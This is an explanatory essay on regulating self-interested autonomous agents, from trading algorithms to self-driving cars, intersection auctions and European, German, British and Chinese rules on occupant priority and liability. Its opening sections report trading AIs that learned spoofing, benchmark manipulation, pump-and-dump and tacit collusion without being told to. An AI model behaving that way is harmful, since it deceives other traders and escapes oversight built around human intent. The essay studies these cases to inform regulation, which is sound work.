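Trading software is allowed to favour its owner only within limits, and it can learn to cross them without anyone telling it to. The computer scientist Michael Wellman and the finance scholar Uday Rajan used trading agents as a case study in regulating autonomous software. Their main example is an agent that looks for arbitrage, the chance to profit from different prices for the same asset. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) gives the example of a share that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. The agent can buy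 in the first market and sell in the second for a profit of $2 before transaction costs, though a price may move before it completes both trades.

Wellman describes four levels of behaviour, in order of increasing aggression:

1. The agent searches passively for price differences.
2. It amplifies them by deliberately moving the market.
3. It creates new ones, for example by inventing financial instruments or fragmenting a market.
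4. It maliciously subverts markets.

The agent has the same goal at every level, but the amount of initiative it takes in pursuing that goal changes. At the first level, its self-interest can be useful to others, because buying in the cheap market and selling in the expensive one pulls the two prices together. At the fourth, it might hack into accounts to report false events that move prices, as in an example Kumar gives.

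Spoofing, a second-level tactic, means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Wellman illustrates it with UK Financial Conduct Authority data on the trader Michael Coscia. Coscia's program first placed a genuine order to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Over the next quarter of a second, it added three sell orders totalling 261 lots, which made the price look about to fall. Other traders sold Coscia the 17 lots, and the program cancelled its sell orders within about 30 milliseconds. It then placed false buy orders for 309 lots to make the price look about to rise, and sold the 17 lots at 115.88. The whole cycle took 0.609 seconds.

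Spoofing works only if other traders pay attention to the displayed orders. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, model one group of traders who use those orders to predict prices and another who ignore them. Wellman's talk reports that a spoofer can exploit the first group. Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the orders, but they would lose useful information about the market.

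Drivers can do something similar. A car that edges into a junction to make others brake, when it isn't yet going to pull out, sends a false signal for its user's benefit. A learning system rewarded for short trips might start doing this without anyone programming it to.

### Rules about intent

In American law, spoofing is placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. Prosecutors could apply that definition to Coscia because a person had chosen the strategy. At Coscia's trial in 2015, which ended in a conviction, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act like a decoy.

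A program that learns its own strategy may leave no such evidence. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) points out that a human trader can hardly spoof by accident, but an agent trained to make money may discover that spoofing pays. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023), Wellman reported that an AI in his group's research learned to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only objective was profit. He calls this an "AI loophole", because the law generally assumes that people make the decisions. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, add that it is unclear what would count as an intention in such software.

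Other experiments suggest that it is not hard for a program to discover how to manipulate a market. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites a study in which a program interacting with trend-following traders in an artificial market discovered "pump and dump", which means buying to push up a price and then selling.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports simulations in which several learning algorithms traded on private information about an asset. They could earn most as a group by trading cautiously, but each could gain in the short run by trading aggressively. With little random noise in the market, they learned to hold back because aggressive trading moved the price past a threshold and the others then retaliated. With a lot of noise, they held back because they had learned to avoid aggressive strategies after a few bad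 results, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". In a further study, algorithms that could plan ahead learned to exaggerate a genuine price rise and profit from traders who followed the trend. None of the algorithms communicated or had instructions to cooperate.

Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because they come from algorithms rather than human volunteers, who know that they are in an experiment. But real markets contain people and programs that the simulation left out, so the results show that such behaviour can arise, not how common it is.

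Regulators don't always have to prove intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Regulators can also hold firms to standards of care. In 2012 Knight Capital deployed new software that sent millions of bad orders and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate risk controls, even though nobody had intended this.

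The same approach suits cars. A regulator can measure how much risk a car imposes on cyclists, and require the manufacturer to show that it tested for that risk, without having to establish whether the planner "meant" to favour its passenger.

### What makes a partial agent tolerable

Society tolerates trading software that favors its user largely because the people on the other side of a trade have consented, their losses are mainly financial, and a neutral exchange enforces the rules. These conditions hold only partly on the road.

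Someone selling shares knows that the buyer wants a low price, and can refuse to sell. Pedestrians have not consented in this way to the cars around them. The occupants of two cars are more like two traders, though they have not negotiated over the risk.

Money can compensate a trader for a loss, and exchanges can cancel trades made at obviously mistaken prices, but nobody can undo a collision. The comparison with finance is much better when only a few seconds of delay are at stake on the road. A car that competes for a gap without endangering anyone behaves rather like a trader who bids first.

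Even finance does not fully meet these two conditions. As Kumar notes, the 2008 crisis cost trillions of dollars in output and displaced millions of people, many of whom had never traded anything. Regulators restrict what traders may do to each other partly to protect people who don't trade. If partiality in finance needs limits because it can hurt outsiders, partiality in cars needs stricter limits, because outsiders are the people it is most likely to injure.

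The greatest difference is that roads have no neutral exchange. A trading program can only submit an order, and the exchange's matching engine determines what happens to it. When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, the same planner that acts for the passenger also sets how much room the cyclist gets and carries out the manoeuvre. Traffic law limits what the planner may do, but the police usually get involved only afterwards.

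Courts have long divided roles in the same way. A lawyer argues for one client, and a judge who favours neither side decides. People accept the lawyer's partiality because the other side can have a lawyer too and neither lawyer decides the case. Lawyers also have duties to the court that resemble the ban on market manipulation, such as not presenting evidence they know to be false. On this model, a car could request what is best for its passenger as long as something else made the decision.

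The comparison is limited because the parties to a case usually have time to prepare and a chance to appeal, while a cyclist has neither, and nobody to represent her. A lawyer who favours a client also only makes arguments, whereas a car that favours its user controls a tonne or more of metal. Courts do not treat everyone equally in practice either, because a rich client can hire a better lawyer. Proposals to let cars bid for the right of way would similarly favour richer users.

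### Cars that request and a controller that decides

A junction can have a neutral controller, which open roads lack. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2014) describes a system that Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed in 2008. Each approaching car has a "driver agent" that requests a reservation by sending the car's size, speed, expected arrival time and intended turn to an "intersection manager". The manager simulates the car's path through the junction and grants the request if the path does not conflict with an existing reservation. Otherwise the car has to try again later. In simulations with balanced traffic and only automated vehicles, delays were far shorter than with traffic lights.

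The driver agent acts for its user, while the manager handles requests in the order they arrive. This treats all users alike but ignores how much a delay matters to each, so a person about to miss a flight gets no priority over someone on a routine shopping trip.

Vasirani and Ossowski therefore added an auction. Each car bids money for the patches of road it needs at specific times, and the manager looks for the combination of compatible bids with the highest total value. In simulations, drivers who bid more waited less, but no bid could eliminate the delay, because a high bidder could still be stuck behind a low one. At a single junction, the average delay was longer than under first come, first served, because the manager was no longer set up to let through as many cars as possible.

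To reduce this cost, they let junctions compete across a network, each with a minimum price that rises and falls with demand:

new price = old price × (1 + excess demand / capacity)

If a junction can handle 20 cars from one road and 25 want to cross, a price of 10 cents rises to 12.5. If only 15 want to cross, it falls to 7.5. In a simulation based on Madrid's main roads, this pricing system produced shorter average travel times than first come, first served. But the prices also steered drivers away from busy junctions, whereas drivers in the comparison took whichever route would be quickest on empty roads. Part of the improvement therefore came from better routes, not from letting impatient people pay.

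### Do auctions favour the rich?

Auctions are supposed to give the road to whoever values it most, but a bid also reflects what a person can afford. A cleaner who will lose her job if she is late may bid 20 cents, while a rich man on his way to lunch bids a dollar. The manager applies the same rule to both bids, as an exchange would, and lets the man through first.

*Auction-based autonomous intersection management* (Carlino, Boyles and Stone, 2013) tests a system in which a "wallet agent" bids for each passenger. One version divides the money left for the trip equally among the remaining junctions. People further back can also add money to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. If car B bids 30 cents and car G, waiting behind it, adds 20, they beat a rival lane's bid of 40. Together they pay 40 cents, the amount of the rival's bid, split in proportion to their own bids, so B pays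 24 and G pays 16. G has to bid again to cross, and may lose to newcomers.

To stop poorer drivers from waiting indefinitely, the system adds 1 cent to a lane's bids and multiplies the total by the number of seconds its driver has been stuck. A bid of 2 cents therefore counts as 90 after half a minute, and even drivers who bid nothing eventually become competitive. Other adjustments favour cars leaving crowded roads and cars whose paths are compatible with those of cars already crossing.

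Carlino and colleagues simulated 30,000 drivers in each of four American cities. They compared the auctions with a first-come, first-served rule and with a system that gave every driver an equal vote. The table shows the average trip time in seconds.

| City | First come, first served | Equal votes | Auction | Equal votes, adjusted | Auction, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,696 | 4,337 |
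| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,240 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,593 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,599 | 3,488 |

Much of the benefit did not require money. In Seattle, equal votes saved 87% as much time as the auction. In San Francisco, equal votes with the adjustments did as well as the plain auction. Austin is the best case for bidding, since the adjusted auction clearly beat the adjusted equal votes. In Baton Rouge, the plain auction made trips longer. Carlino and colleagues ran only three trials per city and set the adjustments by hand, so they draw no firm conclusion. Levin and Boyles, in *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*, suspect that randomness explains the benefits of auctions over first come, first served.

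The data also show roughly how much a bigger budget shortened a driver's trip. Under the plain auction, Seattle's average trip time is about 6% lower when each driver's time is weighted by budget. With the adjustments, the difference falls to under 3%. But the researchers assigned budgets at random, so the results can't show whether the drivers with bigger budgets were rich or in a hurry.

Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, raise a legal version of the objection by examining Vasirani and Ossowski's auction under Spanish law, which treats roads as public property that all citizens may use equally. Authorities may still treat users differently for good reasons, such as by restricting heavy lorries or polluting vehicles. Tolls can also be lawful if people remain free to move around. But the auction has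 a minimum price and no maximum, so someone who cannot pay might be unable to cross at all, and prices could rise at every junction in a congested district. Santos and colleagues would require a price cap and either a free route or a free crossing after a wait, with the car telling its user how long the wait would be.

Another answer is to replace money with credits. Carlino and colleagues suggest giving every driver the same number each week or month, to spend on one urgent trip or spread over many. The credits would belong to people rather than cars, so that a rich household couldn't get more by buying another car. *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020) describes a related scheme in which drivers who give way today earn "karma" that raises their priority tomorrow. Under either scheme, each car can seek priority for its user as aggressively as the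 user likes, but nobody starts with more influence than anyone else. *Pay for intersection priority* (2020) keeps money but proposes that drivers who go first pay those who wait, as a way to serve people with different needs while raising social benefit. A poor driver would probably still wait more than others, but would at least be paid something for the delay.

None of these schemes lets pedestrians bid. Vasirani and Ossowski's system also assumes that every vehicle can communicate with the manager, which leaves out older cars and most bicycles. A city could reserve crossing time for these people, but a public authority would have to decide how much, because no wallet agent would bid for them.

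The auctions also let passengers buy only time, not safety at another person's expense, because the manager never grants two conflicting reservations, whatever anyone bids. According to *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), this protection depends on the cars following the rules and waiting when they lose. If a tyre bursts halfway across, or a child runs into the junction, the car has no time to request a new reservation, so its own planner has to decide whom to protect.

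## What laws and manufacturers have chosen

Some lawmakers have already restricted whom the car's planner may favour. The best-known rule goes back to a remark in October 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's future self-driving cars would save the people inside them. He reasoned that a car has good control over what happens to its own passengers, while a person outside may still be hurt even if the car sacrifices the passengers for them.

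Von Hugo's reason supports acting on good estimates, but not favouring passengers. Suppose that protecting the passenger kills a pedestrian and leaves the passenger with a 5% risk of death, while protecting the pedestrian kills the passenger and leaves the pedestrian with a 40% risk. An impartial car would also protect the passenger, because 1.05 expected deaths are fewer than 1.40. If the car could protect either person equally well, von Hugo's reason would no longer apply.

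Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, quickly issued a correction denying that it had decided in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

### The German ethics commission

Germany's transport minister had just appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for such cars. It first met on 30 September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and its 14 members included a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in a report titled *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Rule 9 covers accidents that the car cannot avoid:

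- The software may not distinguish between people by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The last point resembles Kauppinen's argument that those who create a danger should bear it. The rule would protect a sunbather in a park from a car leaving the road. Its effect in the tunnel problem is less clear, because it does not define involvement, and a child who runs into the road has arguably become involved.

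The commission held that nobody may oblige a car's user to give up her life for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. A passenger may therefore refuse to be sacrificed, but her car may not save her by sacrificing a bystander. A defender of the alter ego view could add a similar constraint to Scheffler's prerogative. The commission also shared some of Millar's worry about paternalism. It described a driver on a hillside road who must go over a cliff or risk hitting children, and objected that a programmer who settled the choice in advance, even correctly, would take the decision away from the driver. However, none of the commission's rules gives users an ethics setting.

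The commission was less clear about whether numbers should count. It compared programming that minimises victims to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody can tell who they will be. It said this justification holds only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally. Giving occupants priority in every car would fail that condition, because it protects frequent riders more than people who walk. The commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and admitted that its members could not agree about cases in which all of them are already in danger. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, finds these passages confused. They are easier to reconcile if the commission was distinguishing between choosing a rule before anyone knows who will be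 hurt and deciding to kill a particular person, but it never says which of these describes programming a car.

### What became law in Germany

Germany put part of rule 9 into its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021, which allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), each vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If harm to someone's life is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

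Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the rule about people who are not involved. According to the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the law does not expressly prohibit "quantitative assessments", so a manufacturer may be free to compare the number of people at risk. The Act also does not rank occupants against people outside the car.

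A 2022 decree filled that last gap. Kirchmair calls the provision the "Mercedes rule" and describes it as a response to the 2016 remark. The text, which the German traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon reproduces, first requires the car to avoid collisions by emergency braking, or by swerving if that endangers nobody. If the car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not treat protecting those people as less important.

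The decree also constrains ordinary driving. When a car must give way, its calculated time to collision with whoever has priority must stay above three seconds, unless the manufacturer can justify a smaller margin. A vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time, so a passenger in a hurry cannot make the car pull out 20 metres in front of it.

### What the European Union requires

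The European Union adopted a similar rule in August 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, or that park themselves. It bars any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also provides that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of people inside it.

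In the simple formula, this rules out any w above 0.5 when lives are at stake. It does not require w to equal 0.5, since a car that put most of the risk on its own occupants, as Kauppinen recommends, would also comply. The regulation therefore rules out the selfish version of the alter ego view and uniform occupant priority, even at a modest 0.6, without fully adopting the impartial mediator view.

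Both provisions come under the heading of critical traffic scenarios and concern human life, so they do not clearly cover minor injuries or lost time. For normal traffic, the regulation requires safe speeds, "appropriate distances" from other road users and obedience to local traffic rules. It does not specify how a car on a narrow road should balance its passenger's safety against a cyclist's.

Automated vehicles could also pass the general safety test while shifting risk from their occupants to other people. The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users together is higher than with a human driver. In an invented example, human-driven shuttles cause 10 units of expected harm to their occupants and 10 to other people, while automated ones cause 4 and 12. The total falls from 20 to 16, so the automated shuttles pass this test although people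 outside are worse off.

In 2020, a panel of experts appointed by the Commission had proposed a stricter standard in its report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. It recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, should face more risk than from conventional driving. The shuttles in the example would fail this standard. The experts also suggested that cars might have to behave differently around vulnerable people to protect them equally. Kirchmair notes that the panel offered no concrete solution for dilemma cases and called for public involvement instead.

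One technical limit in the regulation shows how the interests of people inside and outside the vehicle can conflict. Where passengers may stand or ride without seat belts, the vehicle may not normally accelerate or brake at more than 2.4 m/s², because they could fall. At that limit, it needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h, compared with 4.3 metres under hard braking at 8 m/s². The regulation allows stronger braking in emergencies, depending on the risks to occupants and other road users. The shuttle's programmers still have to decide how likely a collision with a pedestrian must be before the shuttle brakes hard enough that standing passengers could fall.

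Proving that a car had favoured its occupants would be hard. The regulation requires the car to record events such as collisions and the start of emergency manoeuvres, with the time, place, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not require a record of the manoeuvres that the planner considered and rejected. An investigator could see that the car swerved towards a cyclist, but might need the manufacturer's data to find out whether the car had an option that was safer for the cyclist.

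Kirchmair objects more broadly that general rules such as "reduce harm" leave manufacturers a great deal of freedom, and that laws meant for software need numbers. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to settle these questions instead of leaving them to companies or car owners, and that it may even permit a car to sacrifice one person to save several. Most German legal scholars reject this last claim because they think such a sacrifice violates human dignity. The dispute matters less for occupant priority, because German and EU law already forbid favoring occupants when a car cannot save everyone.

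### Countries that have left the matter open

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. They began gathering evidence for the statement in June 2025. The Act does not rank occupants against other people or forbid weighting people by age or sex. The statement could do either, but a comparison with careful drivers would not settle how to rank occupants against others, since such drivers differ in how much risk they would accept for a stranger.

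China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines on driving automation on 23 July 2025. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) reports that they prioritise human life both inside and outside the vehicle and call for systems to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. They also ask developers to document their algorithms and make that documentation accessible. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) describes them as aiming to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation* (2025) lists fairness among their basic principles. Minimising harm to everyone suggests an impartial car, but none of these accounts mentions a ban on giving occupants extra weight, and the guidelines do not bind companies as the German decree does.

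United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve vehicles, focus on preventing collisions. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and must avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a documented case that their systems are safe. The technical standard described in *Sécurité routière*, a catalogue entry from Senegal's standards body, ASN, covers ethical considerations for fully automated vehicles but gives no guidance on which outcomes to aim for.

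| Rules | Weighting people by personal traits | Priority for occupants |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Forbidden | Forbidden at the expense of people not involved in the risk |
| German Act of 2021 and decree of 2022 | Forbidden | Forbidden when lives conflict |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Forbidden | Forbidden when lives conflict |
| EU expert report, 2020 | Advises against discrimination in general | No fixed rule for dilemma cases |
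| UK Act, 2024 | Open | Open |
| Chinese guidelines, 2025 | Warn against algorithmic discrimination | Open |
| UN Regulation 157 | Open | Open |

Bans on discriminating between people by traits such as age or health have spread further than bans on favoring occupants, probably because manufacturers lose little by following them. Current cars cannot reliably tell a pedestrian's age or health, and few buyers would pay for that ability.

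### Driving modes already on sale

No manufacturer offers an ethical knob, but Tesla drivers can choose how aggressively their car's software drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is at level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, so the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road and is still legally the driver. In October 2025 Tesla brought back a speed profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry", the next profile down. Gentler profiles include "Chill" and "Sloth".

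A faster profile mainly benefits the people in the car. Driving five miles at 40 mph instead of 30 saves two and a half minutes. But if a car at each speed brakes equally hard from the same point, the faster one is still going about 26 mph where the slower one stops, and a pedestrian standing there would take nearly all of the impact.

Contissa and colleagues' knob adjusts how the car weighs the passenger's life against other people's lives, while a speed profile adjusts how it weighs her time against everyone's safety, including her own. A faster profile gives mobility more weight relative to risk in the planner's total cost. A user may pick "Hurry" every morning even if she would never choose to sacrifice a cyclist in a dilemma.

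American regulators have mostly dealt with such modes by enforcing traffic law. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its software could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software was meant to do this only when it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby, but Tesla removed the feature with an update. After "Mad Max" returned, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it was seeking information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The same month, it opened an investigation into reports that Tesla's software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

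NHTSA's answer applies only while a person is responsible for the driving. In a fully automated vehicle in Europe, a profile that broke the speed limit would be illegal, because the vehicle itself must comply with traffic rules. Several profiles could still be lawful if they differed only in following distance or how readily they overtook.

The German commission was more tolerant of risky driving than its rules on accidents might suggest. It saw a person's freedom to overrule the machine and drive more aggressively, or above an advisory speed limit, as an expression of autonomy, and said safety need not always come before freedom. But it also wanted manufacturers to program cars to drive defensively and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible. Neither statement clearly covers a speed profile, which the user chooses and the software carries out.

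### Robotaxis

A robotaxi passenger neither owns the car nor controls how it drives. She picks the destination, and the fleet operator sets the speed, following distance and emergency response for all its cars. EU rules require fully automated vehicles to let occupants request a stop and, if the safety concept includes a remote operator, call that person. The rules don't give passengers a right to ask for a faster merge or a narrower gap. The remote operator can order the car to stop or change its itinerary but may not drive it.

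This weakens the third premise of the argument for the alter ego view, that the car is its user's agent. A robotaxi's passenger chooses the destination, but the operator decides how the car treats everyone on the way. The operator has a commercial reason to please its passengers, but it also deals with the same pedestrians, police and regulators every day, and a single bad crash can endanger its permission to operate in a city.

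In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 robotaxi rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had provided about 15 million rides in 2025 and was aiming for a million a week by the end of 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Both were expanding quickly, so these totals have probably risen since.

Private buyers have had far less choice. The most advanced cars they could buy in Europe have been at level 3, where the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when asked. Mercedes-Benz won approval for its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2021 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. In January 2026 the company said it would leave the system out of its revised S-Class for the time being. China had approved no level 3 cars when Li wrote in July 2025. That December it permitted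 two models on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

Germany's Act allows driverless vehicles, but its decree makes private ownership impractical. The keeper (the person or company that runs the vehicle) must have it test-driven and checked every day and fully inspected every 90 days. The keeper must also provide a technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely and normally needs an engineering or technical qualification. A commuter with one car cannot spread these costs over many vehicles as a fleet operator can.

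EU rules have also limited companies since 2022 to registering 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) started to lift this cap for cars that park themselves. Under the regulation, these cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that enter their path, so they should never have to choose between victims. The first fully automated function free of the cap may therefore be one that hardly raises the question of whether a car should side with its user.

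### Who pays after a crash

Liability gives companies a financial reason to care about people outside the car, and its strength depends on who counts as responsible.

| Arrangement | Who sets the driving style | Who usually answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car with speed profiles | The manufacturer offers profiles and the driver picks one | The driver, and the manufacturer if the system was defective |
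| Level 3 car with the system engaged | The manufacturer | The driver, keeper or manufacturer, depending on the country and circumstances |
| Driverless vehicle under German law | The manufacturer | The keeper and its insurer, and the manufacturer for defects |
| Robotaxi | The operator, often also the developer | The operator, and the manufacturer for defects |

A manufacturer can be held liable for a crash at level 2 even though the driver is responsible for the car. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was pressing the accelerator and had looked away from the road. The jury awarded about $243 million against the company.

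In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle must generally compensate people the vehicle injures, even if nobody was at fault. The Act adds compulsory insurance for the technical supervisor. CMS notes that the supervisor does not count as a driver but may be liable for negligence, and that German and EU discussions may shift more liability to manufacturers. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The German commission compared accident-avoidance software to an airbag. If an airbag kills someone, that death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths.

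Under Britain's 2024 Act, a company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives itself. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under China's guidelines, human drivers are responsible up to level 2, and drivers, developers or manufacturers are responsible at levels 3 and 4, depending on the circumstances. At level 5, Wang reports, the automated system is generally the "primary responsible entity". Software cannot pay damages, so some person or company would still have to be liable. Robotaxi services are starting in Japan, but the country has not yet settled who is responsible, according to *レベル４自動運転車の安全な普及のためのガイドライン* (2026), guidelines from the traffic-safety association IATSS.

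These rules push companies strongly towards obeying traffic law, whatever the passenger would prefer. A breach is easy to prove, and the company may have made the same choice in every car it runs. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

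German law goes further and requires a driverless vehicle to put itself into a safe state if it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. In Lin's example of a branch blocking the lane, the car would have to stop and wait for help from its technical supervisor, despite the danger from traffic behind.

Obeying the law is not the same as counting everyone equally, and liability based on fault can even encourage occupant priority. Suppose a death costs a company €10 million whenever it has to pay, and that it always pays for its own passengers. For pedestrians, it pays in 90% of cases if its car broke a traffic rule and in 20% if the pedestrian did. (The figures are invented.) A company that minimised its costs would weigh a passenger's death at €10 million and the pedestrian's at €9 million or €2 million:

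car at fault: w = 10 / (10 + 9) = 0.53
pedestrian at fault: w = 10 / (10 + 2) = 0.83

The company would have a financial reason to value its passenger's life five times as highly as that of someone crossing illegally. This is much like Millar's example, in which the car protects its passenger whenever the car is not legally at fault. If the company had to pay in full for every death, regardless of fault, both values would be 0.5.

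Europe forbids companies to program a car to put its occupants ahead of people outside it in an emergency, no matter what doing so would save. The United States had no comparable federal rule at the start of 2026, so how an American robotaxi was programmed to weigh a careless pedestrian's safety depended largely on its operator's own standards and on what the company expected a jury to decide.
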